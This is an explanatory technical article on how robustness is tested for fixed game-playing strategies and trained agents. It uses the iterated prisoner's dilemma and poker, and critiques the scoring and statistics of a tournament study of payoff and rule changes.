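# Testing robustness with fixed strategies and with learned agents: what each can and cannot show

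## What is being tested when an agent is tested for robustness

In game theory and machine learning, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program that plays poker or the controller of a simulated robot. Its robustness is how well it performs when something around it changes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) counts new environments, unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar co-players among the changes a robust agent should cope with. Researchers test robustness mainly by writing a strategy by hand, holding it fixed and changing the environment, or by training an agent, usually with reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward signal), and testing the trained agent.

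The iterated prisoner's dilemma can illustrate robustness tests of both fixed strategies and learned agents. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Tit-for-tat is a hand-written strategy that cooperates first, then copies the opponent's previous move. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3 points and mutual defection pays 1. If two copies of tit-for-tat play 200 rounds, both cooperate throughout and collect 600 points each. If the two payoffs are swapped, the copies make the same moves but collect 200 points each. Against an opponent that always defects, the same swap raises tit-for-tat's score from 199 to 597 (it gets nothing in the first round either way). Comparing these scores is already a robustness test of a fixed strategy. It uses two opponents and one perturbation, which is a deliberate change made to see how performance responds.

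In the other design, a researcher trains an agent on the original payoffs, stops the training, swaps the payoffs and scores the agent. If the training happened to produce tit-for-tat, the totals will be exactly the same as those above. But two questions arise that don't apply to the hand-written rule. Would a second training run have produced the same agent? Would more training under the new payoffs have taught it to defect?

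Training can lead an agent to a fixed strategy that is already known. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against a collection of more than 170 opponents. When they limited a deterministic agent's memory to the last round, training produced the rule known as Grim or Grudger, which cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects otherwise.

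### The prisoner's dilemma and the round robin

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* names the four payoffs. Each player receives the reward $R$ if both cooperate and the punishment $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation $T$ and the cooperator the sucker's payoff $S$. A prisoner's dilemma requires $T > R > P > S$. Each player then earns a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does ($T > R$ and $P > S$), yet two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. The repeated game usually adds the condition $2R > T + S$, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns to exploit each other. The standard values are $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$. Swapping the values of $R$ and $P$ breaks the required ordering, so the altered game above is no longer strictly a prisoner's dilemma. Payoff perturbations often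 have this effect.

A strategy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, for every possible history of play. "Always cooperate" and "always defect" ignore the history. Tit-for-tat uses only the opponent's last move. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) prints the original Fortran program for tit-for-tat, in which a single working line sets the output equal to that move.

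What a robustness test measures depends partly on how it is scored. In Robert Axelrod's two computer tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, around 1980, each entrant played every other entrant, a copy of itself and a player that moved at random. Axelrod ranked the entrants by their average payoff over all matches. Tit-for-tat came first both times, the second time in a field of 63, even though it cannot outscore its opponent in a match. As Harper and colleagues point out, it either draws by mutual cooperation or is the second to defect. It would have ranked near the bottom if the score had been the number of matches won.

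### Why "fixed" and "learned" are not opposites

A fixed strategy is a rule, usually written by a person, that stays the same when the environment changes, though it may still respond to an opponent's moves. A learned agent follows a rule produced by training. If training stops before the test, the agent is a frozen policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a strategy). If the agent keeps updating its rule during or after the change in the environment, it is a continuing learner. Some rules written by people stay fixed and others are updated, and the same is true of rules produced by training.

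| | Unchanging during the test | Still updating during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | Always defect; tit-for-tat | Adaptive tit-for-tat, which adjusts a rate as it plays; Desired Belief Strategy, which analyses its opponent during the match |
| Learned | A lookup table filled in by an evolutionary algorithm, then frozen | A Q-learner, which keeps revising its estimate of what each move will earn |

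A lookup table scored highest in Harper and colleagues' standard tournament. It bases each move on six earlier ones (the opponent's first two and each player's last two), so it has 64 entries, one for each possible combination. Once the algorithm has filled them in, the table is as fixed as tit-for-tat, and the test itself does not distinguish a learned strategy from one designed by hand.

An agent described as immutable can also change its behaviour during a test. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) tests 30 prisoner's dilemma strategies under 20 payoff changes and describes every agent as immutable, but its list includes three Q-learners and an adaptive tit-for-tat. Although the researchers did not change these programs, the programs' behaviour may well have shifted between round 10 and round 90.

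The line between adapting and learning is usually drawn at the end of a match. Harper and colleagues do not let players keep anything acquired in one match for the next. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) draws the same line for trained agents. A policy may use everything it has observed within an episode, which is one complete attempt at a task, but it gets no further training in the test environments. By this convention, an adaptive rule that starts afresh each match counts as fixed.

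Matches that are meant to be independent can affect one another by accident. Knight and colleagues found that the code for Champion, the runner-up in Axelrod's second tournament, never initialised a variable, so a value could carry over from one match to the next. They do not know whether the bug affected the published ranking. With the corrected code, Champion came twelfth.

### What a tester can change

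Payoffs are the simplest thing to change in a matrix game, and for many strategies the effect needs no new matches to work out. Let $f_{CC}$, $f_{CD}$, $f_{DC}$ and $f_{DD}$ be the shares of rounds that end in each pair of moves, with the agent's own move first. Its average payoff per round is

$$\bar{u} = f_{CC}R + f_{CD}S + f_{DC}T + f_{DD}P.$$

If neither player's rule uses points, changing the payoffs doesn't change the share of rounds that end in each of the four outcomes, only how much each outcome adds to the score. This is true of tit-for-tat and of a frozen lookup table, but not of a Q-learner, which learns from its payoffs. It may not be true of hand-written rules either, since Axelrod's tournament gave every program both players' running scores.

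Changes to rules or dynamics alter the outcomes of an agent's actions. Kejriwal and colleagues, for example, remove every card below ten from a poker deck. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of more than sixty robot and control tasks, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) lengthen a simulated robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5 or change the wind.

Changes to observations corrupt what the agent receives without altering the true state of the world, for instance by adding random noise to a sensor reading. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) distinguishes a change in a robot's mass, which alters the robot's true state, from a false reading, which does not. Changes to actions occur between decision and execution. In Harper and colleagues' noisy tournament, for example, each intended move had a 5% chance of being flipped.

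Finally, a tester can change the co-players, either by entering new opponents in a round robin or by adding a second robot arm that gets in the way of the first, as Gu and colleagues do. They treat the extra arm as a disturbance of the environment. Kirk and colleagues accept that another player can always be treated mathematically as part of the dynamics, but they leave multi-agent work out of their survey because, they say, its methods tend to be quite different.

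Tests of fixed strategies and tests of trained agents have tended to change different items from this list. Of the 55 environments for trained agents that Kirk and colleagues catalogued in 2021, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the observations, 20 the rewards and 19 the dynamics. None varies rewards alone, which is the only change Kejriwal and colleagues make to their prisoner's dilemma. Part of the reason is that a trained policy often can't solve the task without some indication of the new goal. Anyone comparing a hand-written strategy's robustness with a trained agent's therefore has to check first that both tests changed the same thing.

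### Three quantities that go by the name of robustness

The most direct measure is an average. Write $A_j(i,m)$ for the score of agent $i$ against agent $m$ under perturbation $j$. With $n$ agents in the pool, which is the set of opponents or partners used for scoring, Kejriwal and colleagues compute

$$r_j(i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m \neq i} A_j(i,m),$$

the agent's mean score against everybody else under that one perturbation. Averaging over all $k$ perturbations gives a single figure, $\bar r(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j r_j(i)$. Kejriwal and colleagues prefer to keep the $k$ numbers apart, and they call an agent robust when the numbers vary little and stay close to its score before the change. They have a point: an agent that scores 0.3 under half the perturbations and 0.7 under the rest has the same average as one that scores 0.5 every time. Either way the result is relative to a list of perturbations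 and a pool of opponents that somebody chose.

For trained agents the common measure is the generalisation gap. Kirk and colleagues define it as

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \mathcal{M}_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, \mathcal{M}_{\text{test}}),$$

the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the training environments minus its expected return in the test environments. In Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, researchers typically train on 200 levels of a game and test on the full range of levels.

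A small gap between training and test performance does not mean that an agent performs well. An agent that acts at random does equally badly in both, so its gap is likely to be zero. The size of the gap also means little if the rewards differ between training and test. If every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is multiplied by 100 at test time, two cooperators go from 600 points to 60,000, a gap of −59,400, though their moves are the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend the gap as a supplement to test performance. For a hand-written strategy, which has no training set, the same subtraction gives only a before-and-after difference.

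Exploitability drops the list of perturbations and looks for the worst opponent. It belongs to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value $v^*$, the payoff that the first player can guarantee on average by playing as well as possible. The exploitability of that player's strategy $x$ is its shortfall from this value when it meets its best reply, the strategy that earns the most against it:

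$$\text{expl}(x) = v^* - \min_y u(x,y).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. Always playing rock has exploitability 1 because it loses every round to paper. Choosing each move at random with probability 1/3 has exploitability 0.

Published exploitability figures often describe a pair of strategies. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages the two players' shortfalls, while a related measure called NashConv adds them, so the NashConv figure for the same pair is twice as large. Exploitability can also be the same for strategies of very different strength. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) observe in *Approximate Exploitability* that a strong chess program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. In large games nobody can compute the best reply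 exactly, so researchers search for an approximation.

Outside zero-sum games, "worst case" can mean two things, because the reply that maximizes the opponent's score may not be the one that minimizes the agent's. In a 200-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, an opponent who knows the length scores most against tit-for-tat by cooperating for 199 rounds and defecting in the last. The opponent then gets 602 points and tit-for-tat gets 597. An opponent who defects in every round does the most damage, holding tit-for-tat to 199 points, but gets only 204. The worst case therefore depends on whether one expects opponents to maximize their own score or minimize the agent's.

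There is also no single value to measure the shortfall from. Two players who always defect are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by switching alone. Two tit-for-tat players are also in equilibrium in a long match whose end neither can foresee. The defectors each earn 1 point a round, while the tit-for-tat players each earn 3. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) notes that strategies from different equilibria can be combined to form another equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but not in games generally. For example, tit-for-tat against always defect is not an equilibrium.

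What does carry over is the gain from deviating. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) defines NashConv as

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \left[ u_i(b_i, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) \right],$$

where $b_i$ is player $i$'s best reply to the others' strategies $\pi_{-i}$. This makes sense in any game, but it measures how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium, which is a different thing from how badly one agent can fare. In the 200-round match two always-defectors have a NashConv of 0. Two tit-for-tat players have a NashConv of 4, since each could gain 2 points by defecting in the last round, and they earn three times as much.

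Kejriwal and colleagues avoid the difficulty by scoring each pairing so that the two players' scores add to one, which makes the contest zero-sum. But this also gives mutual cooperation and mutual defection the same score, one half each, so the scores no longer reflect the difference that made the game a dilemma.

### One agent, or the procedure that produces agents

A test of a fixed strategy estimates the score of one rule. The only uncertainty comes from chance within the matches, such as shuffled cards or opponents that randomise, and playing more matches can make it as small as needed. Knight and colleagues replayed Axelrod's second tournament 25,000 times for this reason.

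A test of a learned agent can have either of two targets. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, set them out for language models, but the reasoning applies to any training that involves chance. A training run starts from a random seed $s$, which settles things like the initial weights of the network, and yields one agent with expected test score $L(s)$. The procedure's own score is the average over seeds, $\theta = \mathbb{E}_S[L(S)]$. From $n_s$ independent runs the estimate is

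$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s} \hat L(S_j),$$

where $\hat L(S_j)$ is the measured score of the agent from run $j$. With a single run, further test matches pin down $L(s)$ ever more precisely and reveal nothing about how far $L(s)$ lies from $\theta$. The two sources of variation need separate measurements, and *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) makes both for a robot arm, by testing the same trained policy twice on the same ten placements and by comparing policies trained from different seeds.

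Someone deploying a particular agent needs $L(s)$, which they can get by training once and testing the agent thoroughly, but someone recommending the training method needs $\theta$. Hand-written strategies such as tit-for-tat have no equivalent of $\theta$ because they are not random draws from a procedure for writing strategies, so an average over 30 of them describes only those 30.

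## Fixed strategies in a game whose payoffs or rules are changed

Kejriwal and colleagues set out to show that agents need to be able to learn after deployment. They studied strategies that can't learn, reasoning that if a good strategy fails once the game changes, something has to update it. They added 10 poker strategies and five rule changes to the 30 prisoner's dilemma strategies and 20 payoff changes, and they describe the whole as the largest collection of its kind to date. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the work under a programme on agents that face unforeseen changes.

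### Thirty strategies and twenty sets of payoffs

The prisoner's dilemma strategies came from the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of more than 200 programs for the repeated game. Every pair played 100 rounds. The default payoffs were $T=10$, $R=6$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, and the changes ranged from harmless to drastic. Changes 1 and 2 multiply every payoff by 100 and by 10. Change 12 sets all four payoffs to 100. Change 19 raises the reward for mutual cooperation to 8,520, above the 1,011 for defecting against a cooperator. Change 20 gives 15,200 to a player who cooperates against a defector and 1,110 to the defector. Two cooperators still get 6 each, and two defectors still get 1 each.

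For each set of payoffs the researchers filled in a 30 × 30 matrix, in which the entry for agents $i$ and $m$ is $i$'s score against $m$. Call the matrix under the default payoffs $A^-$ and the matrix under change $j$ $A_j^+$. Kejriwal and colleagues take two measures from these matrices. Per-agent robustness is the mean score $r_j(i)$ introduced earlier, so each agent has 20 values. They sometimes describe it as a shift in performance, but the formula contains no baseline, and an agent that wins a lot under every change gets a high figure. The other measure, global impact, does compare before with after:

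$$\text{Impact}(j) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq m}\left|A_j^+(i,m) - A^-(i,m)\right|.$$

This is the average distance that a change moves an entry of the matrix, in either direction.

Always cooperate and always defect had the widest spread of robustness values, from about 0.35 to 0.65, while tit-for-tat and its variants had very narrow spreads. A significance test compared each agent's 20 values with its default score and found a shift at the 99% level for 27 of the 30 agents and at the 95% level for one more. It found no significant shift for the other two, an adaptive tit-for-tat and Appeaser, which switches its move whenever the opponent defects. Changes 1, 2 and 3 had minimal global impact, and changes 5 to 8, 14, 15 and 20 had the most.

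Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that robustness depends critically on the choice of strategy, and that tit-for-tat is reliably robust where the two simplest strategies are not. Whether their results support these conclusions depends on how they obtained them.

The paper's scoring for the prisoner's dilemma is unclear. It recommends the win ratio, meaning the proportion of rounds won, but two players who make the same move tie. Under change 9 nobody can win a round, yet every reported entry is 0.5. That would happen if a tie counted as half a win, or if the score were an agent's share of the two players' total points. These two methods give different scores in only a few places.

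### The same moves, scored again

If neither player's rule uses the payoffs, changing them only re-scores a record that already exists.

In 100 rounds against Alternator, which plays C, D, C, D and so on, Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies Alternator's previous move. After the first round, it therefore cooperates when Alternator defects and defects when Alternator cooperates. With Tit-for-tat's move listed first, the outcomes are 1 CC, 50 CD and 49 DC. Under the default payoffs, Tit-for-tat earns $6 + 49 \times 10 = 496$ points and Alternator earns 506, so Tit-for-tat's share is 496/1002, or 0.495. Under change 20, the same 100 rounds give it a share of 0.504.

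| Strategy against Alternator | Record over 100 rounds | Share: default | Share: change 9 | Share: change 20 | Own points: default | Own points: change 9 | Own points: change 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 CC, 50 CD, 49 DC | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.504 | 496 | 1,980,060 | 814,396 |
| Always cooperate | 50 CC, 50 CD | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 300 | 1,003,000 | 760,300 |
| Always defect | 50 DC, 50 DD | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 550 | 1,003,000 | 55,550 |

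Always cooperate goes from a heavy loss to an even heavier win without doing anything differently.

The pattern holds for any record. Write $n_{CC}$, $n_{CD}$, $n_{DC}$ and $n_{DD}$ for the number of rounds with each outcome. In a CC or DD round both players earn the same, so only CD and DC rounds can separate them, and an agent's lead over its opponent is $(T-S)(n_{DC}-n_{CD})$. Its share is therefore

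$$\frac12 + \frac{(T-S)(n_{DC}-n_{CD})}{2\left[\,2R\,n_{CC} + (T+S)(n_{CD}+n_{DC}) + 2P\,n_{DD}\right]}.$$

The reward $R$ and the punishment $P$ appear only in the denominator, which is the total number of points, so they can change the size of a lead but can't reverse it. Whether $T$ is larger than $S$ decides who is ahead.

Comparing $S$ with $T$ sorts the 20 changes almost completely. $S$ is larger in exactly seven of them (5, 6, 7, 8, 14, 15 and 20), the same seven that Kejriwal and colleagues report as having high impact. Comparing these two columns of the payoff table would therefore have been enough to identify the most disruptive changes. $S$ equals $T$ in six (9 to 12, 17 and 18), and all six must produce the same matrix, with 0.5 everywhere off the diagonal. In the remaining seven, $T$ is still larger, so whichever strategy was ahead in a pairing stays ahead.

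Kejriwal and colleagues list the descriptive nature of their study as a limitation. They can measure the impact of a change afterwards but can't forecast the impact of a new one without running the tournament. This limitation largely disappears when the payoffs change and the strategies ignore payoffs, because the counts from one tournament are enough to work out the matrix for any payoffs.

Kretz (2011), in *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Complete Memory-Size-Three Strategies*, had already used this shortcut. The tournament included every deterministic strategy with a given short memory. Kretz counted how often each strategy received each of the four payoffs against each opponent, then applied 17 sets of payoffs to the same counts. All 17 were proper prisoner's dilemmas with $S=0$. In the smallest class, the eight strategies that look only at the opponent's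 last move, always defect earned the most points under every set. Kretz also ran an elimination contest, which repeatedly drops the strategies with below-average totals and recalculates the survivors' totals from their games against one another. Tit-for-tat won this contest under eight sets of payoffs and always defect under nine, although every strategy played the same moves under all 17. The winner depended on whether $T-R$, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, exceeded $P$.

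Re-scoring isolates the effect of a payoff change better than testing trained agents does. The moves stay the same, so the payoff change accounts for the whole difference in score, whereas learning and chance in the training run can also affect a trained agent's score. Anyone can repeat the calculation and, if the strategies are deterministic, get the same result. Trying another thousand payoff tables also takes very little computation.

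The calculation can't show how agents would respond to new payoffs, because fixed strategies don't respond to them. People often change how they play when the payoffs change. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes a classic experiment in which Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had people play seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma that differed only in their payoffs. The rate of cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4%. Re-scoring the moves people made in one version would have given a wrong prediction for another.

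### Why tit-for-tat stays near one half

Tit-for-tat's narrow spread follows from its definition. Suppose the opponent defects $k$ times in a match. Tit-for-tat's only defections are copies, and it copies every one of the opponent's except one made in the last round, which comes too late. It therefore defects $k$ times if the opponent ends with cooperation and $k-1$ times if the opponent ends with defection. Rounds in which both defect add equally to both players' totals. Take them away and what remains is

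$$n_{CD} - n_{DC} = 0 \text{ or } 1.$$

This is true against every opponent and for a match of any length, so the two players' totals can differ by at most the gap between $T$ and $S$ in a single round. Over 100 rounds against Alternator, that one unmatched round accounts for 10 of 1,002 points by default and 14,090 of 1,614,702 under change 20, so the share barely changes.

The guarantee limits the gap in points, but tit-for-tat's share of the points can still change sharply if one round is worth more than all the others together. Against always defect, tit-for-tat's record is 1 CD and 99 DD. By default it gets 99 points to the opponent's 109, a share of 0.476. Under change 20 it gets 15,299 to 1,209, a share of 0.93. If the match is scored by rounds won, with ties counted as half, tit-for-tat's score moves only from 0.495 to 0.505. Even with shares of points, one such opponent among 29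 shifts tit-for-tat's mean by less than 0.02, so one should expect a narrow spread if few opponents defect nearly all the time.

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, prove a more general result. In any symmetric game with two actions, no opponent can get ahead of tit-for-tat by more than the largest payoff difference in a single round, even if the opponent knows the rule and plans indefinitely far ahead. They use the game of chicken to explain why. To beat tit-for-tat a second time, the opponent must first get it to return to the vulnerable move, and in doing so loses as much as the first win gained. All 20 of the altered games are symmetric and have two actions, so we can apply the theorem to all of them without running a match, as long as nothing flips tit-for-tat's moves by accident.

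With three actions, the protection can vanish. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors beats a copier in every round after the first, because the opponent plays paper against the copied rock, scissors against the copied paper, and rock against the copied scissors. Duersch and colleagues construct another three-action game in which a similar cycle gains the opponent 8 points on tit-for-tat every three rounds for as long as the match lasts. Adding a third action to the prisoner's dilemma could therefore have let an opponent keep extending its lead over tit-for-tat, which changing the four payoffs could not do.

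Tit-for-tat's stability comes from copying its opponent in a two-action game and from a score that compares the two players, so it isn't evidence that tit-for-tat can handle changed payoffs or rules. A strategy that copied its opponent would look just as stable in a game where copying was ruinous for both players.

### What a relative score hides

Change 9 sets $R$ and $P$ to 60 and $T$ and $S$ to 20,000. The two players then earn the same in every round, so every share is 0.5. Kejriwal and colleagues write that this makes the choice of strategy irrelevant to the payoff, but that is true only of the *relative* payoff. Each player earns 60 if they make the same move and 20,000 if they make different ones. Two copies of tit-for-tat would collect 6,000 points each in 100 rounds, while tit-for-tat and Alternator collect nearly two million each because their moves happen to differ in almost every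 round.

An agent that learned to do the opposite of its opponent would be far better off under change 9, but its score in the matrix would still be 0.5. The measure couldn't detect any benefit from learning in six of the 20 changes, which is a problem for a study meant to show that agents need to learn.

Kejriwal and colleagues say that change 20 makes cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning the better move whatever the opponent does. This is true for relative score, since a cooperator ties with another cooperator and beats a defector, but not for a player's own payoff, since defecting against a cooperator earns 1,110 points instead of 6. Over 100 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, switching from constant cooperation to constant defection raises a player's total from 600 to 111,000. The player's share of the two players' combined points falls from 0.5 to 0.07, because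 the opponent gains even more.

The two criteria also rank strategies differently. Against Alternator under change 20, tit-for-tat earns about 54,000 points more than always cooperate does, but its share is 0.504, compared with 0.93 for always cooperate. Two players who agreed to take turns, one cooperating while the other defects, would earn 815,500 points each, while two who always cooperated would earn 600 each. Both pairs would have the same entries in the matrix because each pair would split its points evenly.

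Since the two scores in every pairing add to one, the average off-diagonal entry is 0.5 both before and after any payoff change. If always defect loses ground, its opponents gain exactly as much. A large global impact therefore shows fragility only in the sense that winners and losers swapped places or their margins changed. It can't show that the population did badly, because the average would stay at 0.5 even if a payoff change made every player much worse off.

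Kejriwal and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They limit their claims to two-player zero-sum games and note that a change might alter everyone's welfare in mixed-motive settings. But without their relative scoring, the prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game.

Relative and absolute scores can also differ under ordinary payoffs. When Rapoport and colleagues re-ranked the programs in Axelrod's first tournament by how many opponents each outscored, tit-for-tat dropped from first to last. Across the 15 programs, the rankings by points and by wins had a correlation of −0.103, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a 2004 tournament of 223 programs, which also included some random errors in the moves, the correlation was −0.45, meaning that programs that beat more opponents tended to earn fewer points. Researchers testing robustness therefore have to specify which score should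 be preserved. For an agent meant to be useful, it is usually the agent's own payoff.

### Strategies that read the payoffs

The re-scoring argument doesn't hold for the three Q-learners, and possibly not for a few other strategies. In the Axelrod documentation's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.qlearner*, the Q-learners fetch $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$ at the start of a match. After each round they update an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how good action $a$ is in situation $s$:

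$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

Here $r$ is the payoff just received, $V(s')$ is the highest estimate for the new situation, $\alpha$ sets how fast the agent learns, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight it gives to future payoffs. The agent takes the action with the higher estimate in nine moves out of ten and otherwise picks at random. Multiplying every payoff by 100 multiplies every estimate by 100, so the same action still has the higher estimate, but changing the order of the payoffs can change which action that is.

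The three Q-learners may have had little chance to learn. The code keeps separate estimates of the value of cooperating and defecting for each combination of the opponent's last twelve moves and its total number of cooperations so far. Each new cooperation raises that total, so against an opponent that cooperates now and then, the learner hardly ever encounters the same situation twice. In a new situation, both estimates are zero and the code defaults to cooperation. The payoffs should therefore matter mainly against opponents that defect for more than a dozen rounds in a row. If the copy that Kejriwal and colleagues modified works the same way, these agents behaved for much of the tournament like cooperators that defect about one time in twenty.

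It is less clear whether some other strategies respond to payoffs. Kejriwal and colleagues describe Adaptive as playing a set sequence and then "the best strategy", which suggests that it compares scores. They describe Firm but Fair as defecting if payoffs are low, which could refer either to points or to having just met a defection. Running the tournament under two sets of payoffs with the same random seeds and comparing the moves would settle this. If the moves in a pairing differ, at least one of its agents responded to the payoffs; otherwise, the same moves were just scored differently.

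### Twenty chosen changes are not a sample

The significance test treats an agent's 20 scores as if they came from randomly drawn changes, but Kejriwal and colleagues chose the changes. Two of the changes only rescale the default game and six give everyone 0.5, so the 20 scores contain much less information than 20 independent observations would.

If a pairing's score is the proportion of rounds won, with ties counting half, the problem becomes extreme. Then only the order of $T$ and $S$ matters. Take an agent that ignores payoffs, meets only others that do the same and scores $\tfrac12 + d$ by default. It will score $\tfrac12 + d$ under the seven changes that keep $T$ above $S$, $\tfrac12$ under the six that make them equal, and $\tfrac12 - d$ under the seven that reverse them. The mean of the 20 scores is $\tfrac12$, a distance $d$ from the default, and their standard deviation is $0.858\,d$.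 The test statistic is therefore

$$|t| = \frac{d}{0.858\,d/\sqrt{20}} \approx 5.2.$$

The $d$ cancels. The threshold for significance at the 99% level is about 2.9, so every such agent passes it, whether the changes move its score by 0.2 or by 0.0002. That would explain why tit-for-tat is among the 28 agents with a significant shift despite having one of the narrowest spreads in the study. It would also mean that the "27 of 30" result mostly reflects the list of changes.

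On this scoring, every payoff-blind strategy also averages one half over the 20 changes, because the list happens to contain as many reversals as non-reversals. If ten changes had kept $T$ above $S$ and four had reversed their order, always defect would have looked robust and always cooperate would have looked poor.

Testing an agent on several changes could support a claim about how it would handle future ones if the testers defined the range of changes it might face and then drew from that range at random. Kejriwal and colleagues don't claim to have done this. They note that real changes may be gradual or come several at once, unlike the discrete ones they made. Without a defined range, the result for each change is best interpreted separately.

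### Poker rules that do change the play

In the poker experiment, each pair of strategies played 1,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em, and a strategy's score was its share of the money at the end. Each player gets two private cards and combines them with up to five shared ones. Players bet before the first three shared cards (the flop) are dealt and again at each later stage. The ten strategies ranged from one that acts at random, through simple rules like "call whatever the opponent bets", to two multi-stage programs called Background V1 and V2.

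Kejriwal and colleagues made five changes to poker. They had players exchange hands before the showdown, shuffled the ranking of hands, shuffled the ranking of individual cards, removed every card below ten from the deck, or limited players to calling or folding before the flop and to going all-in or folding on it.

Some of these changes alter what the agents do even though their rules stay the same. One agent, Call-AT, calls before the flop if it holds a pair of sevens or better, or two cards from ten to ace. With a full deck, 208 of the 1,326 possible starting hands qualify, about one in six. If the deck has no cards below ten, every hand qualifies, so a cautious player becomes one that always calls. Restricting the bets has a more direct effect, since an agent whose rule is to raise has to do something else.

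Exchanging hands before the showdown is closer to re-scoring. The agents bet on the cards they were dealt and then win or lose with the other player's, so their decisions within a hand stay the same, though later hands can differ because the money carries over. Yet this change had the largest global impact, about 0.09, followed by the betting restriction at about 0.07. The shortened deck had a much smaller impact, even though it transformed the play of at least one strategy. A rule change's effect on scores is evidently a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. If both players in a pairing start to play more loosely, their shares of the money may barely change.

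The random player had the highest average robustness of the ten. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that a rule change can't easily harm a strategy with no pattern to disrupt. That may explain why the random player's scores varied little, but not why they were high. Per-agent robustness is a mean score, so a player has to win to get a high one. The random player was already winning before any rule changed. Background V1 held between 0.46 and 0.56 of the money against most opponents but only 0.24 against random play.

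A simpler explanation is that many of the opponents fold to certain bets by rule. Six of the ten strategies fold on the flop whenever the opponent goes all-in, whatever they hold, and Background V1 folds to any bet in the last two betting rounds. A player that picks its actions at random will sometimes go all-in or bet late, and it wins the pot when these opponents fold. Its high score probably comes more from this pool of opponents than from any resilience of random play. A single opponent that called an all-in with a decent hand could have exploited it.

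Poker also needs a control that deterministic prisoner's dilemma strategies don't, which is to replay the default game with new shuffles. Global impact averages absolute differences, so chance alone makes it positive. If the final share in a pairing varies between runs of 1,000 hands with a standard deviation of 0.03, playing the unchanged game twice would produce an impact of about 0.034. The replays would show how much of the smaller impacts the cards alone could produce.

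## Fixed strategies whose moves are sometimes flipped by error

Changing the payoffs doesn't change the moves that fixed strategies make, so the record of one tournament is enough to calculate the scores under any payoffs. Adding action noise can change later moves, so that record is no longer enough. If a player chooses to cooperate but the move comes out as a defection, the opponent responds to a defection, and the player may then respond to that response. The strategies are the same, but they now act on a different history, so the tester has to play the matches again or calculate how errors spread.

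Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, use the term noise level for the probability that a player carries out one move after choosing the other. In an example from the Axelrod documentation's *Include noise*, two copies of tit-for-tat cooperate for three rounds before an error turns one player's cooperation into a defection. The opponent copies the defection in the next round, while the first player returns to cooperating, and the two then take turns defecting. Four rounds after the first error, a second error turns this alternation into mutual defection.

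### Two copies of tit-for-tat

Suppose each player's move flips with probability $e$, independently of the other's. Every round ends in one of four states, CC, CD, DC or DD, with the first player's move written first. The state determines what both players intend to do next. After CC, both intend to cooperate, so the next state is CC again if neither makes an error. After CD, the first player intends to defect and the second to cooperate, so the next state is DC if neither errs, CC if only the first does, DD if only the second does, and CD if both do.

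| Last round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | $(1-e)^2$ | $e(1-e)$ | $e(1-e)$ | $e^2$ |
| CD | $e(1-e)$ | $e^2$ | $(1-e)^2$ | $e(1-e)$ |
| DC | $e(1-e)$ | $(1-e)^2$ | $e^2$ | $e(1-e)$ |
| DD | $e^2$ | $e(1-e)$ | $e(1-e)$ | $(1-e)^2$ |

A process like this, in which the next state depends only on the present one, is a Markov chain. Each row of the table adds up to 1, as it must, but so does each column, because $(1-e)^2 + 2e(1-e) + e^2 = 1$. If the four states are equally likely in one round, they are therefore equally likely in the next. When $e$ is strictly between 0 and 1, every entry is positive, which guarantees that the chain settles into this distribution and no other, wherever it starts. With $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, each player's long-run average is

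$$\frac{R+S+T+P}{4} = \frac{3+0+5+1}{4} = 2.25$$

points per round, compared with 3 without errors.

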